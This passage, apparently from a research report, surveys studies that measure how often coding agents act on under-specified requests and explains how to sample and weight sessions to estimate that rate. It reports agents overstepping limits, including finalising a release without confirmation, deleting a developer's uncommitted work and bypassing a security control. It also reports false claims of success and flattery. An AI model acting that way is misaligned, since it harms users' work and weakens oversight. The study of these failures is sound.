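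The last assumption is that an agent treats each kind of gap the same way in use as in the test. Reweighting cannot correct for a different harness, a slower user or an agent running overnight, because these change the rates themselves. Researchers can check this by running the test in the product people use and comparing its rates with those in a hand-labelled sample of real requests. The sample would also supply the shares and an estimate of *E*.

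## What do records of real sessions show so far?

In real sessions, users decide for themselves what to leave out, so records of these sessions avoid one weakness of the tests. Nearly all the published records come from programming, where some developers let a tool save their sessions and publish them alongside their code. The records show what the user typed and what the agent did, but seldom what the user wanted. Researchers therefore count visible events, such as complaints, interruptions or clarifying questions.

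### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

In a May 2026 study, Tang and colleagues counted complaints in 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026. They also included 5,785 sessions from an early release of SWE-chat, the public dataset that Kim and colleagues used. Together, the sessions come from 1,639 code repositories.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every breakdown between developer and agent as an episode. A breakdown counted only if the developer corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. A second pass with the same model discarded nearly half of the episodes as unsupported, leaving 16,118.

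The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of these misreadings to an under-specified instruction, as in the pagination case. Misreadings with this cause are the closest match to premature commitment in the published logs.

Premature action, which means acting without looking first, was a cause in 11.11% of all episodes. It often led to a wrong diagnosis. For example, an agent might blame cached data for a failed build when the fault was in one particular file. In another 26.85% of episodes, the cause couldn't be determined from the log. These episodes were concentrated among cases of faulty code and false reports of success, so unclear instructions probably caused few of them.

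In most episodes (90.50%), the developer spent extra effort or lost trust in the agent, but the agent did not damage any system. In 8.44%, the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and in 0.07% (11 episodes), the damage was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, so these cases are mainly examples of disobedience rather than of guessing at an unclear request.

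The 90.50% category includes both one-line corrections and whole days of rework, so it doesn't show that wrong guesses have only minor consequences. A day of rework would certainly make an action consequential. Tang and colleagues also found that agents corrected themselves in only about 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, while 91.49% needed pushback. This is partly because the method would not have counted a mistake as an episode if the agent fixed it before the developer objected.

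### Roughly nine episodes per 100 sessions

The published percentages imply a count of episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent because of an unclear instruction:

16,118 × 0.2695 × 0.4410 ≈ 1,916

In these logs, agents visibly misread an unclear request about 9 times per 100 sessions (0.093 episodes per session across 20,574 sessions). They visibly acted before gathering enough information about as often, with about 1,790 episodes, or close to 9 per 100 sessions.

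A rate of nine episodes per 100 sessions means that at most 9% of sessions had one, because a single session can contain several. If the affected sessions averaged two episodes each, the share would be under 5%.

Episodes do seem to cluster. When a session contained at least one episode of any kind, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time. After a session without any, the figure was 33.6%. If the share of affected sessions, *p*, stays the same from one session to the next, it must satisfy

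*p* = 0.519*p* + 0.336(1 − *p*)

which gives about 41%. There were 78 episodes per 100 sessions, so each affected session had about 1.9 on average. Misreadings of unclear instructions may cluster more or less than episodes in general. If they cluster to the same degree or less, between 5% and 9% of sessions had at least one.

Even an exact share of sessions would not measure the prevalence of premature commitment, because developers mostly complain about guesses that turn out wrong. The count is therefore closer to *E* × *C* × *W*, the rate of wrong results, than to *E* × *C*. It also leaves out wrong guesses that developers fix silently or never notice.

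Other errors make the count too high. In some episodes the agent may only have described a wrong plan, which the developer corrected before the agent changed anything. In others the gap may have been too small to ask about, or the project's files may have contained the answer. Some developers probably formed their preference only after seeing the result. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 9 per 100 sessions.

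### Editors and the command line

About three-fifths of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, where the developer works on the same files as the agent. The rest took place on the command line, mostly with Claude Code, where the developer types a request and the agent carries it out. The per-session figures in this table are calculated from Tang and colleagues' percentages and session counts.

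| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median user messages per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per user turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | about 85 | about 68 |
| Share of episodes with a misread intent | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Share of episodes with an under-specified instruction as a cause | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Episodes with that cause per 100 sessions | about 15 | about 8 |

Episodes were 2.6 times as frequent per turn in editors as on the command line, but only about 1.25 times as frequent per session, because command-line sessions tend to have more turns. The size of the difference therefore depends on which rate is used. For under-specified instructions, however, editors had roughly twice as many episodes even per session.

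The two groups used different agents for different work, so these figures don't show that moving an agent from an editor to the command line would reduce misunderstandings. Developers on the command line may write more complete instructions, or they may watch less closely and object to fewer mistakes. Damage caused by command-line agents more often went beyond the code they were working on. It affected the state of the project in 31.03% of damage cases, compared with 12.70% in editors, and outside systems in 7.82%, compared with 1.60%.

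Episodes per turn fell by a large amount between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by 0.000264 per day, or about 12 episodes per 100 turns over the whole period. Some of the fall probably reflects a changing mix of sessions, because command-line sessions have fewer episodes per turn and made up more of the data in later months. Tang and colleagues also checked whether each kind of failure's share of episodes changed over time within each setting, and they found no significant trend for misread intent in either one.

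### Pushback on half of all prompts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool called Entire.io and agree to make their logs public. The April 2026 release had nearly 6,000 sessions, and by September the dataset had almost 18,000, from 589 users.

Tang and colleagues' results aren't independent of the SWE-chat findings, because the early SWE-chat release supplied 28% of their sessions, including more than two-thirds of their command-line sessions. The figures on incomplete first requests from Kim and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues also come from SWE-chat. Any habits peculiar to the developers in SWE-chat will appear in all four studies.

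In the September version, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on 50.2% of prompts, up from about 44% of turns in April. The pushback label covers bug reports and changes of direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so a prompt can count as pushback even if the original request was complete and the agent followed it exactly.

The measured rate of pushback depends heavily on the definition. In April, Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 39% of turns, while Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 command-line turns, although many of the sessions were the same. One reason for the nearly eightfold difference is that Baumann and colleagues label each message separately, whereas Tang and colleagues count one episode per breakdown, even if the developer complains about it four times. Tang and colleagues also discard doubtful cases.

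Some interruptions happen before the agent has committed to anything. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which the agent prepares a plan before changing any code. In the April release, leaving this mode was the agent's last step in 32% of interrupted turns. The user had apparently seen the plan and stopped the agent before it acted on it. Such interruptions may prevent premature commitments, so a study that counted them as failures would make closely supervised agents look worse.

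Baumann and colleagues also sort sessions by how the user behaves. The most common type is the expert nitpicker, who keeps to one goal and makes precise corrections. A vague requester gives a broad, underspecified goal and leaves most decisions to the agent, and a mind changer switches goals partway through. In April, among sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 47% had nitpickers and 5% had mind changers. At most 48% had vague requesters, and probably fewer, because another category covered users who fit none of these types.

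The vague requester label is better at describing how much a user intervenes than how much the first request left out, so the share of vague requesters isn't an estimate of *E*, the share of requests with a consequential gap. Under its instructions, the judge should apply the label to users who mostly give short commands or pick from options that the agent offers. But picking an option may be how the user supplies the missing information. The instructions also favor the nitpicker label for a user who starts with an incomplete request and then corrects the result in detail, which is common when an agent has guessed wrong.

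### How often does Claude Code ask?

In September, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. It asked more often when the user wanted it to write or restructure code (6.8%) than when they wanted an explanation or tests (2.7%). The April figure for all turns was 1.4%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a different impression. It analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

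Anthropic charts asking rates by complexity but gives no overall figure. A rough minimum can be estimated from its interruption rates, which were about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced users. If Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted, it probably asked in more than 5% of turns. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their own rate was so much lower.

| | SWE-chat | Anthropic |
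|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Users | Developers who publish their logs | Users of interactive Claude Code |
| Median length of a turn | Under 1 minute | About 45 seconds |
| Turns that users interrupted | About 5% (April release) | About 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced users) |
| Turns with a clarifying question | 3.0% to 3.2% | Probably over 5% |

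Anthropic's data include private and company projects, while SWE-chat has only public ones. SWE-chat also covers later months and newer versions of the model. The tasks may also differ in complexity, and Anthropic found that questions are more frequent on harder tasks. But turns were about equally long in both datasets, and users interrupted at similar rates, so differences in users or tasks seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

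More likely, the two studies count different things. Interruptions are easy to identify because the user stops the agent while it is working, but clarifying questions are harder to define. Baumann and colleagues' examples suggest that they count uses of AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the user a set of options. An agent can also ask a question without the tool, by ending its reply with "Should I update the tests as well?"

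Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and work out why the agent had stopped. The reasons included asking for test results and for a password or other access. This method could count many questions that AskUserQuestion does not record. That is probably the main cause of the disagreement, but confirming it would require applying both definitions to the same sessions.

The counting method seems to matter even within SWE-chat. The April release contained 2,171 uses of AskUserQuestion and about 63,000 prompts, or 3.4 uses per 100 prompts, but the published rate was 1.4% of turns. Some of the difference could come from turns in which the agent used the tool several times. The rate rose from 1.4% to about 3% between releases, but Baumann and colleagues report that it stayed fairly stable from January to September. The rise is therefore more likely to come from new users or a change in processing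 than from agents learning to ask.

The count of turns may also include some that no person started. Kim and colleagues collected the first request from each SWE-chat session and found that more than half of these "user" messages were written by another agent or inserted by a tool. Baumann and colleagues filter out data that appear to come from bots, but some machine-written prompts may remain. If half of the turns they count began with such a prompt, and the agent never asked a question in those turns, an overall rate of 3% would mean that the agent asked a question in 6% of the turns that a person started.

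Product features may also affect how often an agent asks questions. Anthropic warns that its result could partly reflect Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature in which the agent is supposed to discuss the work before doing it. Users who plan more often would probably see more questions from the same model. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

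### What an asking rate leaves out

Agents ask many questions for reasons other than an incomplete request. According to Anthropic, only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results, 12% to get credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

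If the same shares applied to SWE-chat's rate of about 3%, the agent would ask about a vague request in only 0.4% of turns. Including questions about which approach to take, some of which also fill a gap in the request, would raise this to 1.5%. These figures are rough illustrations, since the two studies probably don't count the same questions.

Some of the questions agents ask are closer to requests to finish. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines a small set of real Claude Code sessions in which people used the agent to speed up low-level code. The agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them offered the user an option to accept the current state or stop. The largest improvements came after the user questioned the agent's approach or a limit it claimed to have reached, and none of them followed a message that supplied missing information. An agent that asks often therefore isn't necessarily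 better at noticing gaps in the request.

Agents also ask questions because the user wants to stay in control. In *PersonaCUABench*, which uses simulated users, agents working on tasks that required action asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, compared with 16% where the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were requests for confirmation. A dataset with many cautious users could therefore have a high asking rate even if their requests are unusually complete.

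The rate at which an agent asks questions doesn't measure how often it failed to ask. Let *a* be the share of turns in which the agent asks a question, and *E* the share of turns with a consequential gap. If *E* is at least as large as *a*, the share of turns in which the agent fails to ask about such a gap is between *E* − *a* and *E*. It is *E* − *a* if every question addresses a consequential gap, and *E* if none does.

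If *a* is 3% and 20% of turns have a consequential gap, the agent fails to ask in 17% to 20% of all turns. With the same *a*, if only 3% of turns have a gap, it fails to ask in 0% to 3%. When questions are this rare, the rate of failing to ask depends almost entirely on *E*, which nobody has measured per turn in these logs. Also, not every failure to ask is a premature commitment.

*CLEAT* (2026) compares several ways of training agents to ask for missing details, using a mix of vague and complete instructions. Agents that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether an instruction needed a question. This difference could come from questions about complete instructions, which a count of questions about vague ones leaves out.

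For the same reason, Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks more on complex tasks is only weak evidence that it asks when it should. Suppose that 5% of turns on simple tasks have a consequential gap, and the agent asks about it in 4% of all turns. On complex tasks, 20% of turns have a gap, and the agent asks about it in 10% of all turns. The agent asks two and a half times as often on complex tasks, and every question is useful, but the share of turns in which it fails to ask about a gap rises from 1% to 10%. Anthropic suggests that the extra questions show some calibration, meaning that the model's behaviour reflects its uncertainty. That could be true even if the agent misses far more gaps on complex tasks.

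Interruptions also give partial evidence of missing information. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, these interruptions occurred in between 1.6% and 2.9% of turns. Some of those users were probably filling a gap the agent should have asked about. Others were correcting a mistake in the code, and the published category doesn't separate the two.

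### What users remember

Researchers can also learn about failures by asking users, which doesn't require access to their logs. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 people with substantial experience of using agents. Each participant first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then read short scenarios about five of 23 kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them.

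Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure from memory, and their descriptions covered only 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading the scenarios, participants reported experiences of all 23 kinds. How often people recalled a kind of failure had practically no correlation with how often they had experienced it (rank correlation −0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it beforehand. A survey that relies on memory alone could therefore badly misjudge which failures are common.

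Under-escalation is the kind of failure closest to premature commitment. It occurs when an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking the user first. It is broader than premature commitment because it includes cases where the request was clear but the action still needed approval.

Mittal and colleagues developed their categories from 163,487 Reddit posts, in which they found 6,623 accounts of failure. Of these, 276 (4.2%) concerned under-escalation, where agents ask too little, and 81 (1.2%) concerned agents that asked unnecessarily. These counts don't measure how often agents make each mistake, because an unauthorised deletion makes a more memorable post than a needless question. The researchers used Reddit to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common they were, and the frequency of each kind on Reddit had almost no relation to what their participants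 had experienced.

The survey's figures are also imprecise, because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. For example, 5 of 17 said that an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 13% to 53%.

A larger survey would narrow the interval but still wouldn't give the rate per session. The study measures whether someone has ever experienced a failure, which becomes more likely the more they use agents. If a failure occurs in 1 session out of 200, someone who has had 250 sessions has about a 71% chance of having experienced it at least once. At a rate of 1 in 20, almost everyone with that many sessions would have experienced it. A large share of people could therefore have seen an agent act without asking, even if it happens rarely.

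The participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If they are right, studies that rely on user complaints will tend to overrepresent milder failures.

### Work other than coding

No published log study appears to measure premature commitment in agents that do other kinds of work, such as sending email, making purchases or managing records. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study used agents for other tasks, including writing (71%) and administration (55%), but nearly half were software engineers, and the study collected their opinions and memories, not session records.

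The closest thing to a log of agents' work outside coding is Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as sending a message) by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The rest included customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each making up no more than a few percent of the total. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, which the company considers an upper bound, and that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

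Anthropic could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so an email to a customer might have followed either a complete request and a careful check or a guess. The sample also includes some simulated actions, which Anthropic can't always tell apart from real ones.

The 0.8% figure may also be too reassuring, because one job can involve many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call jobs would include at least one irreversible call. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible calls tend to be concentrated in certain jobs, such as those that send messages to customers.

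## What should be counted, and which sessions should be sampled?

Published counts from real logs are hard to compare because the studies used different units and groups of users. To be comparable, an estimate has to specify the users, products and period it covers, the unit it counts in and the event that counts as a failure. For example, it could give the share of June's sessions in which a particular agent, used in a code editor by customers in the United States, committed prematurely at least once. The broader question of how often coding agents commit prematurely is too vague to have one answer.

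Including turns in which the agent used no tools can change the measured failure rate. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026. In about 20% of turns the agent used no tools, so it had no chance to take a consequential action. A failure rate of 4% of all turns would therefore be 5% of the turns in which the agent used tools. A reader who compared one product's 4% of all turns with another's 5% of tool-using turns could see a difference where there is none.

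### Sessions, requests and actions

Suppose a log holds 100 sessions. Ninety are short, with 2 user requests and 5 agent actions each, and 5% of them contain a premature commitment. The other 10 are long, with 20 requests and 200 actions each, and 40% of them contain one. The expected number of affected sessions is 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40 = 8.5. Suppose also that each affected session contains exactly one premature commitment, and that a tenth of all requests have a consequential gap.

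| Unit | Failures divided by units | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 8.5 ÷ 100 | 8.5% |
| Request | 8.5 ÷ 380 | 2.2% |
| Request with a consequential gap | 8.5 ÷ 38 | 22% |
| Action | 8.5 ÷ 2,450 | 0.35% |

Users can use the rate per session to estimate how often a piece of work will be affected. The rate per request with a gap is the *C* of the earlier formula, and it is the best of the four for judging the agent because it doesn't depend on how carefully users write. It also takes the most work to measure, since someone has to find the gaps first. The rate per action is poor for both purposes, because an agent could lower it by reading twenty more files before making the same guess.

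Rates per session also have a weakness, because long sessions offer more chances to fail. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of committing prematurely in each turn, a session of 3 turns has about a 6% chance of containing a failure, and a session of 15 turns has a 26% chance. In the Copilot data, the median session has 3 turns, and a tenth of sessions have 15 or more. A product that attracts long sessions will look worse per session than one that attracts short ones, even if both use the same agent. An estimate per session should therefore include the rate per request and the distribution of session lengths.

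The turn is a safer unit than the session for comparing models. About 6.4% of Copilot sessions switched models, always between turns, so a failure in one of these sessions can be attributed to a single model even though the whole session cannot.

Reports that leave the unit of counting unclear can be impossible to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. On 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%), the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, so the number of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it from what Anthropic published.

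### Why sampling actions goes wrong

Logs often store one action per line, so it is tempting to draw lines at random and examine the session that each one came from. In the example above, 2,000 of the 2,450 actions belong to the ten long sessions. The share of drawn actions that lead to an affected session is

(450 × 0.05 + 2,000 × 0.40) ÷ 2,450 ≈ 34%

That is four times the true rate of 8.5% per session, and drawing more actions would only bring the result closer to 34%.

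Anthropic warns that software work makes up more of its sample of nearly a million tool calls than it would of a sample of deployments, because software work involves repeated file edits. The company's figure of 0.8% irreversible actions is therefore a share of agent actions, and the share of jobs or customers affected could be quite different.

The bias is easy to correct if the log records how many actions each session contained. The researcher divides each drawn session's weight by that number, so a session 40 times as likely to be drawn counts a fortieth as much. In the example, this brings the estimate back to 8.5%. Anthropic couldn't do this because it couldn't link its tool calls into sessions.

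The Copilot data suggest that the bias would be large. The median session has 13 tool calls, the mean is 43.6, and a tenth of sessions have more than 111. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software compacts it by dropping or summarising older messages. This happens in 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions contain 38.9% of all tool calls, so a random sample of tool calls would include them five times too often. Their failure rate may well be unusual, because compaction typically removes about 73% of the text the model is working from, which could include an answer the user gave earlier. If 20% of these sessions and 5% of the others contained a premature commitment, the rate per session would be 6.2%, but the estimate from a sample of tool calls would be 10.8%.

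Sampling turns over-represents long sessions, and sampling sessions over-represents busy users. Liu, Qiu and colleagues class 30% of Copilot's users as coders, who read, edit and run code in roughly equal measure. Judging by the medians for each type of user, coders account for very roughly half of all sessions and four-fifths of all turns. A per-turn estimate therefore mostly describes the agent's work with coders. That is fine for measuring the agent's total output, but misleading for measuring what a typical customer experiences.

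### Who is missing

However well researchers sample, their results apply only to the list of sessions they draw from, called the sampling frame. The sessions in public logs are rather atypical. SWE-chat, for example, covers only volunteers with public projects, and about 16% of its sessions come from a single repository owned by the company that makes the logging tool.

Searching GitHub for signs of agents doesn't solve the problem. Agents often leave traces, such as a configuration file or a note in the record of a change, but Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?* that users can switch all of these off. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) concludes that a significant amount of agent activity in new projects goes undetected.

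Abandoned sessions are a more serious omission, because users may abandon a session precisely when the agent has guessed wrong. SWE-chat saves a session only if the developer keeps some of the work. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much the missing sessions could lower their average success score, which is 73.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 0.9 × 73.2 = 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

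The same calculation is more worrying when the failure is fairly rare. Suppose 6% of saved sessions show premature commitment, but 10% of all sessions were abandoned and never saved. The true rate is 5.4% if none of the abandoned sessions had the failure and 15.4% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but if 30% of them had it, the true rate would be 8.4%, and reading more saved sessions wouldn't reveal this. Correcting the estimate requires finding out how many sessions were abandoned and reading some of them, which is possible if the product saves every session as it happens.

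Published logs can also omit parts of a session. SWE-chat leaves out images that users attached to their messages. A developer who types "make it look like this" above a screenshot has given the agent a complete instruction, but someone labeling the session from the published log would probably count it as under-specified.

### Simple and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every session on the list has the same chance of selection, and the estimate is the share of sampled sessions with the failure. If the true rate is 5.8%, a sample of 1,000 sessions gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. The sample should cover at least a whole week, because weekend sessions on Copilot are fewer but involve more tool calls. A sample taken only on a Tuesday would miss some of the longer work.

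Simple random sampling gives imprecise estimates for small groups. Suppose 95% of a product's sessions involve coding, with a failure rate of 5%, and the other 5% involve sending email, with a failure rate of 15%. Of 1,000 random sessions, only about 50 would involve email, and the margin of error on their failure rate would be around 10 percentage points. In a stratified sample, the researcher splits the sessions into groups and draws from each separately. With 500 sessions of each kind, the margin for email shrinks to about 3 points. The overall failure rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their real shares of sessions, which is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5%.

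The margin of error on the overall figure grows from 1.4 to 1.8 points, because only half the sample now comes from coding sessions, which make up most of the total. That loss of precision seems worthwhile if wrong guesses do the most harm in email. Splitting sessions by whether a user was present, or by whether the agent ran an irreversible command, would be useful for the same reason. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that 0.3% of actions in an early release of SWE-chat matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder, so a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain about three of them.

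### Reviewing suspicious sessions more often

Researchers usually don't know in advance which sessions contain a premature commitment, but an automatic screen that takes little compute can pick out likely ones. It might flag sessions that contain pushback or irreversible commands, or that get a high score from a small model. In a two-phase sample, the screen runs on every session, and reviewers then read a random selection of the flagged sessions and a random selection of the rest.

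Suppose the screen flags 8% of 100,000 sessions. Reviewers read 400 of the 8,000 flagged sessions and find the failure in 200. They also read 600 of the 92,000 unflagged sessions and find it in 12. The estimate is

0.08 × (200 ÷ 400) + 0.92 × (12 ÷ 600) = 0.040 + 0.0184 ≈ 5.8%

If reviewers pooled their 1,000 sessions, they would report 212 failures, or 21%, which is too high because they deliberately oversampled suspicious sessions. Reading only flagged sessions and assuming that the rest were clean would give a rate of 4% and miss nearly a third of the failures.

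The general rule is to weight each sampled session by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged session had a 5% chance (400 in 8,000), so it stands for 20 sessions. An unflagged one had a chance of about 0.65%, so it stands for about 153. The 200 failures among flagged sessions thus represent 4,000 failures and the 12 among unflagged sessions represent 1,840, for a total of 5,840 failures in 100,000 sessions. If *π* is a session's chance of selection and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is the sum of *y*/*π* over the sample divided by the sum of 1/*π*.

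The uncertainty comes from both groups. The variance is

0.08² × (0.5 × 0.5)/400 + 0.92² × (0.02 × 0.98)/600 ≈ 0.0000317

The standard error is 0.56 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.7% to 6.9%. A simple random sample would need about 1,700 sessions to be as precise. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged sessions, where each failure found carries a large weight, so reading fewer of them to save money would be a mistake.

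Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a refined version of this every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Instead of a yes-or-no flag, each item has a risk score from an existing safety model, and its chance of selection is proportional to

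views × (risk score + *ε*)

where *ε* is a small positive number that keeps every item in the draw, however safe it looks. Views are in the formula because Pinterest wants a rate per view. For a rate per session they would drop out.

The risk score affects only which items get labeled. A worse safety model usually widens the interval without biasing the estimate, because the weights correct for the score's effect on sampling. This makes the design attractive for agents, where nobody yet has a good detector of premature commitment and a mediocre one could still save labeling work. The weights can't correct wrong labels, however. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which uses similar sampling with labels from a language model, describes its estimate as unbiased only for the category "as defined by the labeling rubric".

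Sampling can also rely too heavily on a screen. A session with a 1-in-5,000 chance of selection represents 5,000 sessions, so finding one failure among such sessions would add 5 percentage points to the estimate for a log of 100,000. Dobi and colleagues advise increasing the influence of the risk score only until the sample contains enough positive cases, and monitoring how much the uneven weights reduce precision.

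Across Pinterest's rules, the measured prevalence of prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users. People who look at prohibited content may not want to report it. Complaints about coding agents are also incomplete, so it is better to use them to sample some sessions more heavily than to study only the sessions with complaints.

### Several sessions from one user

Sessions from the same person tend to resemble each other. Someone who writes terse requests does so every day, and someone whose project has excellent documentation benefits from it in every session. A sample with many sessions per user therefore contains less information than a sample of the same size spread across more users. Repeated runs of one task in a test have the same limitation.

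The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of sessions per user and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, with users now in place of tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish, a statistician who published it in 1965. With 2,000 sessions, 10 per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The sample is worth 2,000 ÷ 2.8, or about 714 independent sessions, and the confidence interval is about 67% wider than the simple formula suggests.

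A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that sessions in the same SWE-chat repository had correlations of 0.082 for how much an agent left out of its final report and 0.155 for how far it departed from its plan. Both are habits of agents in real projects, though neither is premature commitment. Their release had 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. If every repository had supplied the same number, the sample would be equivalent to between 1,100 and 1,800 independent sessions. The effective sample can shrink more with other kinds of data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reported a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones.

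A single very large cluster reduces precision the most. In SWE-chat's September release, the tool maker's own repository supplies 16% of nearly 18,000 sessions, so anything peculiar to that project has a 16% weight in any average across sessions. If sessions from the same repository have a correlation of 0.1, this repository alone adds 0.16² × 0.1 = 0.00256 times the variance of a single session, which is about the total variance of an average over 390 independent sessions. For conclusions about other projects, the full dataset would therefore be less precise than a sample of 400 independent sessions. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by capping the number of sessions from any one repository or by reporting that project separately.

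When clusters vary in size, it is better to compute the uncertainty from the data than from the formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to do this using clustered standard errors, which account for how much sessions in the same cluster deviate from the average together. The correction disappears if the sessions deviate independently, and each cluster counts as a single observation if they always deviate together. The method needs a fair number of clusters to work well, so it would be unreliable in a study of five companies.

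A provider can largely avoid clustering by drawing sessions at random from all its users. The median Copilot user had 2 sessions in the week studied, and nine in ten had no more than about 8, so 2,000 sessions drawn at random from 13.5 million would come from almost 2,000 different people. Drawing one session from each of 2,000 random users would also avoid clustering, but it would give someone with one session as much influence as someone with fifty. To estimate a rate per session, the researcher would have to weight each session by the number of sessions its user had.

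Sampling several sessions per user is sometimes worthwhile because it saves money. If researchers interview users about what they meant, asking one person about five sessions is cheaper than recruiting five people. With 200 users and a correlation of 0.2 between sessions from the same user, five sessions each provide as much information as 556 independent sessions, and ten each provide as much as 714. The total can't exceed 1,000, however many sessions each user contributes. Going from five to ten doubles the number of sessions to read but adds less than 30% more information, so after the first few sessions per user, the money is better spent on recruiting new users.

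### How many sessions are enough

The number of sessions needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is. To get a 95% margin of *h* on a rate *p*, a simple random sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

independent sessions. The table uses a margin of one-fifth of the rate, for example 5% plus or minus 1 point. The last column gives the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

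| True rate | Sessions for a margin of one-fifth | Sessions to find at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 380 | 14 |
| 5% | about 1,800 | 59 |
| 1% | about 9,500 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 96,000 | 2,995 |

For rare failures, each sample size in the middle column gives slightly under 100 expected failures. Precision depends on how many failures the reviewers find rather than how many sessions they read. All the sample sizes in the table have to be multiplied by the design effect, so with 10 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.2 between sessions from the same user, 1,800 sessions becomes about 5,100.

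Judging by the log studies, premature commitment may occur in several percent of sessions, in which case a few thousand sessions would be enough for a useful estimate. Its irreversible forms are presumably far rarer and would need a larger sample. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may need about a million samples. The paper's method reduces this work by steering a model's output towards the rare event as the model writes, so it can't be applied to sessions that have already happened.

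A good screen helps reviewers find rare failures, but the overall rate also depends on how many the screen misses. Suppose it flags 1% of sessions, and reviewers find an irreversible premature commitment in 9% of those. The flagged sessions contribute 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate. If the reviewers also read 2,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing, the rate there could still be as high as 0.15%. The overall rate could therefore be between 0.09% and about 0.24%, even ignoring sampling error in the flagged group. To rule out a large share of missed cases, reviewers need either to read many more unflagged sessions or to have independent evidence that the screen seldom misses such cases, perhaps from users who reported data loss.

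### Sampling again as agents change

An estimate for June may be wrong by September, since new models and harnesses appear every few months. The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh random sample each month, using the same definitions and selection rules. Pinterest does this daily and uses one sample for many breakdowns, such as by country or by age of content. For agents, the useful breakdowns would be by model version, harness and kind of work. But Copilot users ran more than 27 models in a single week, and the less popular ones would need a stratum of their own to appear in useful numbers.

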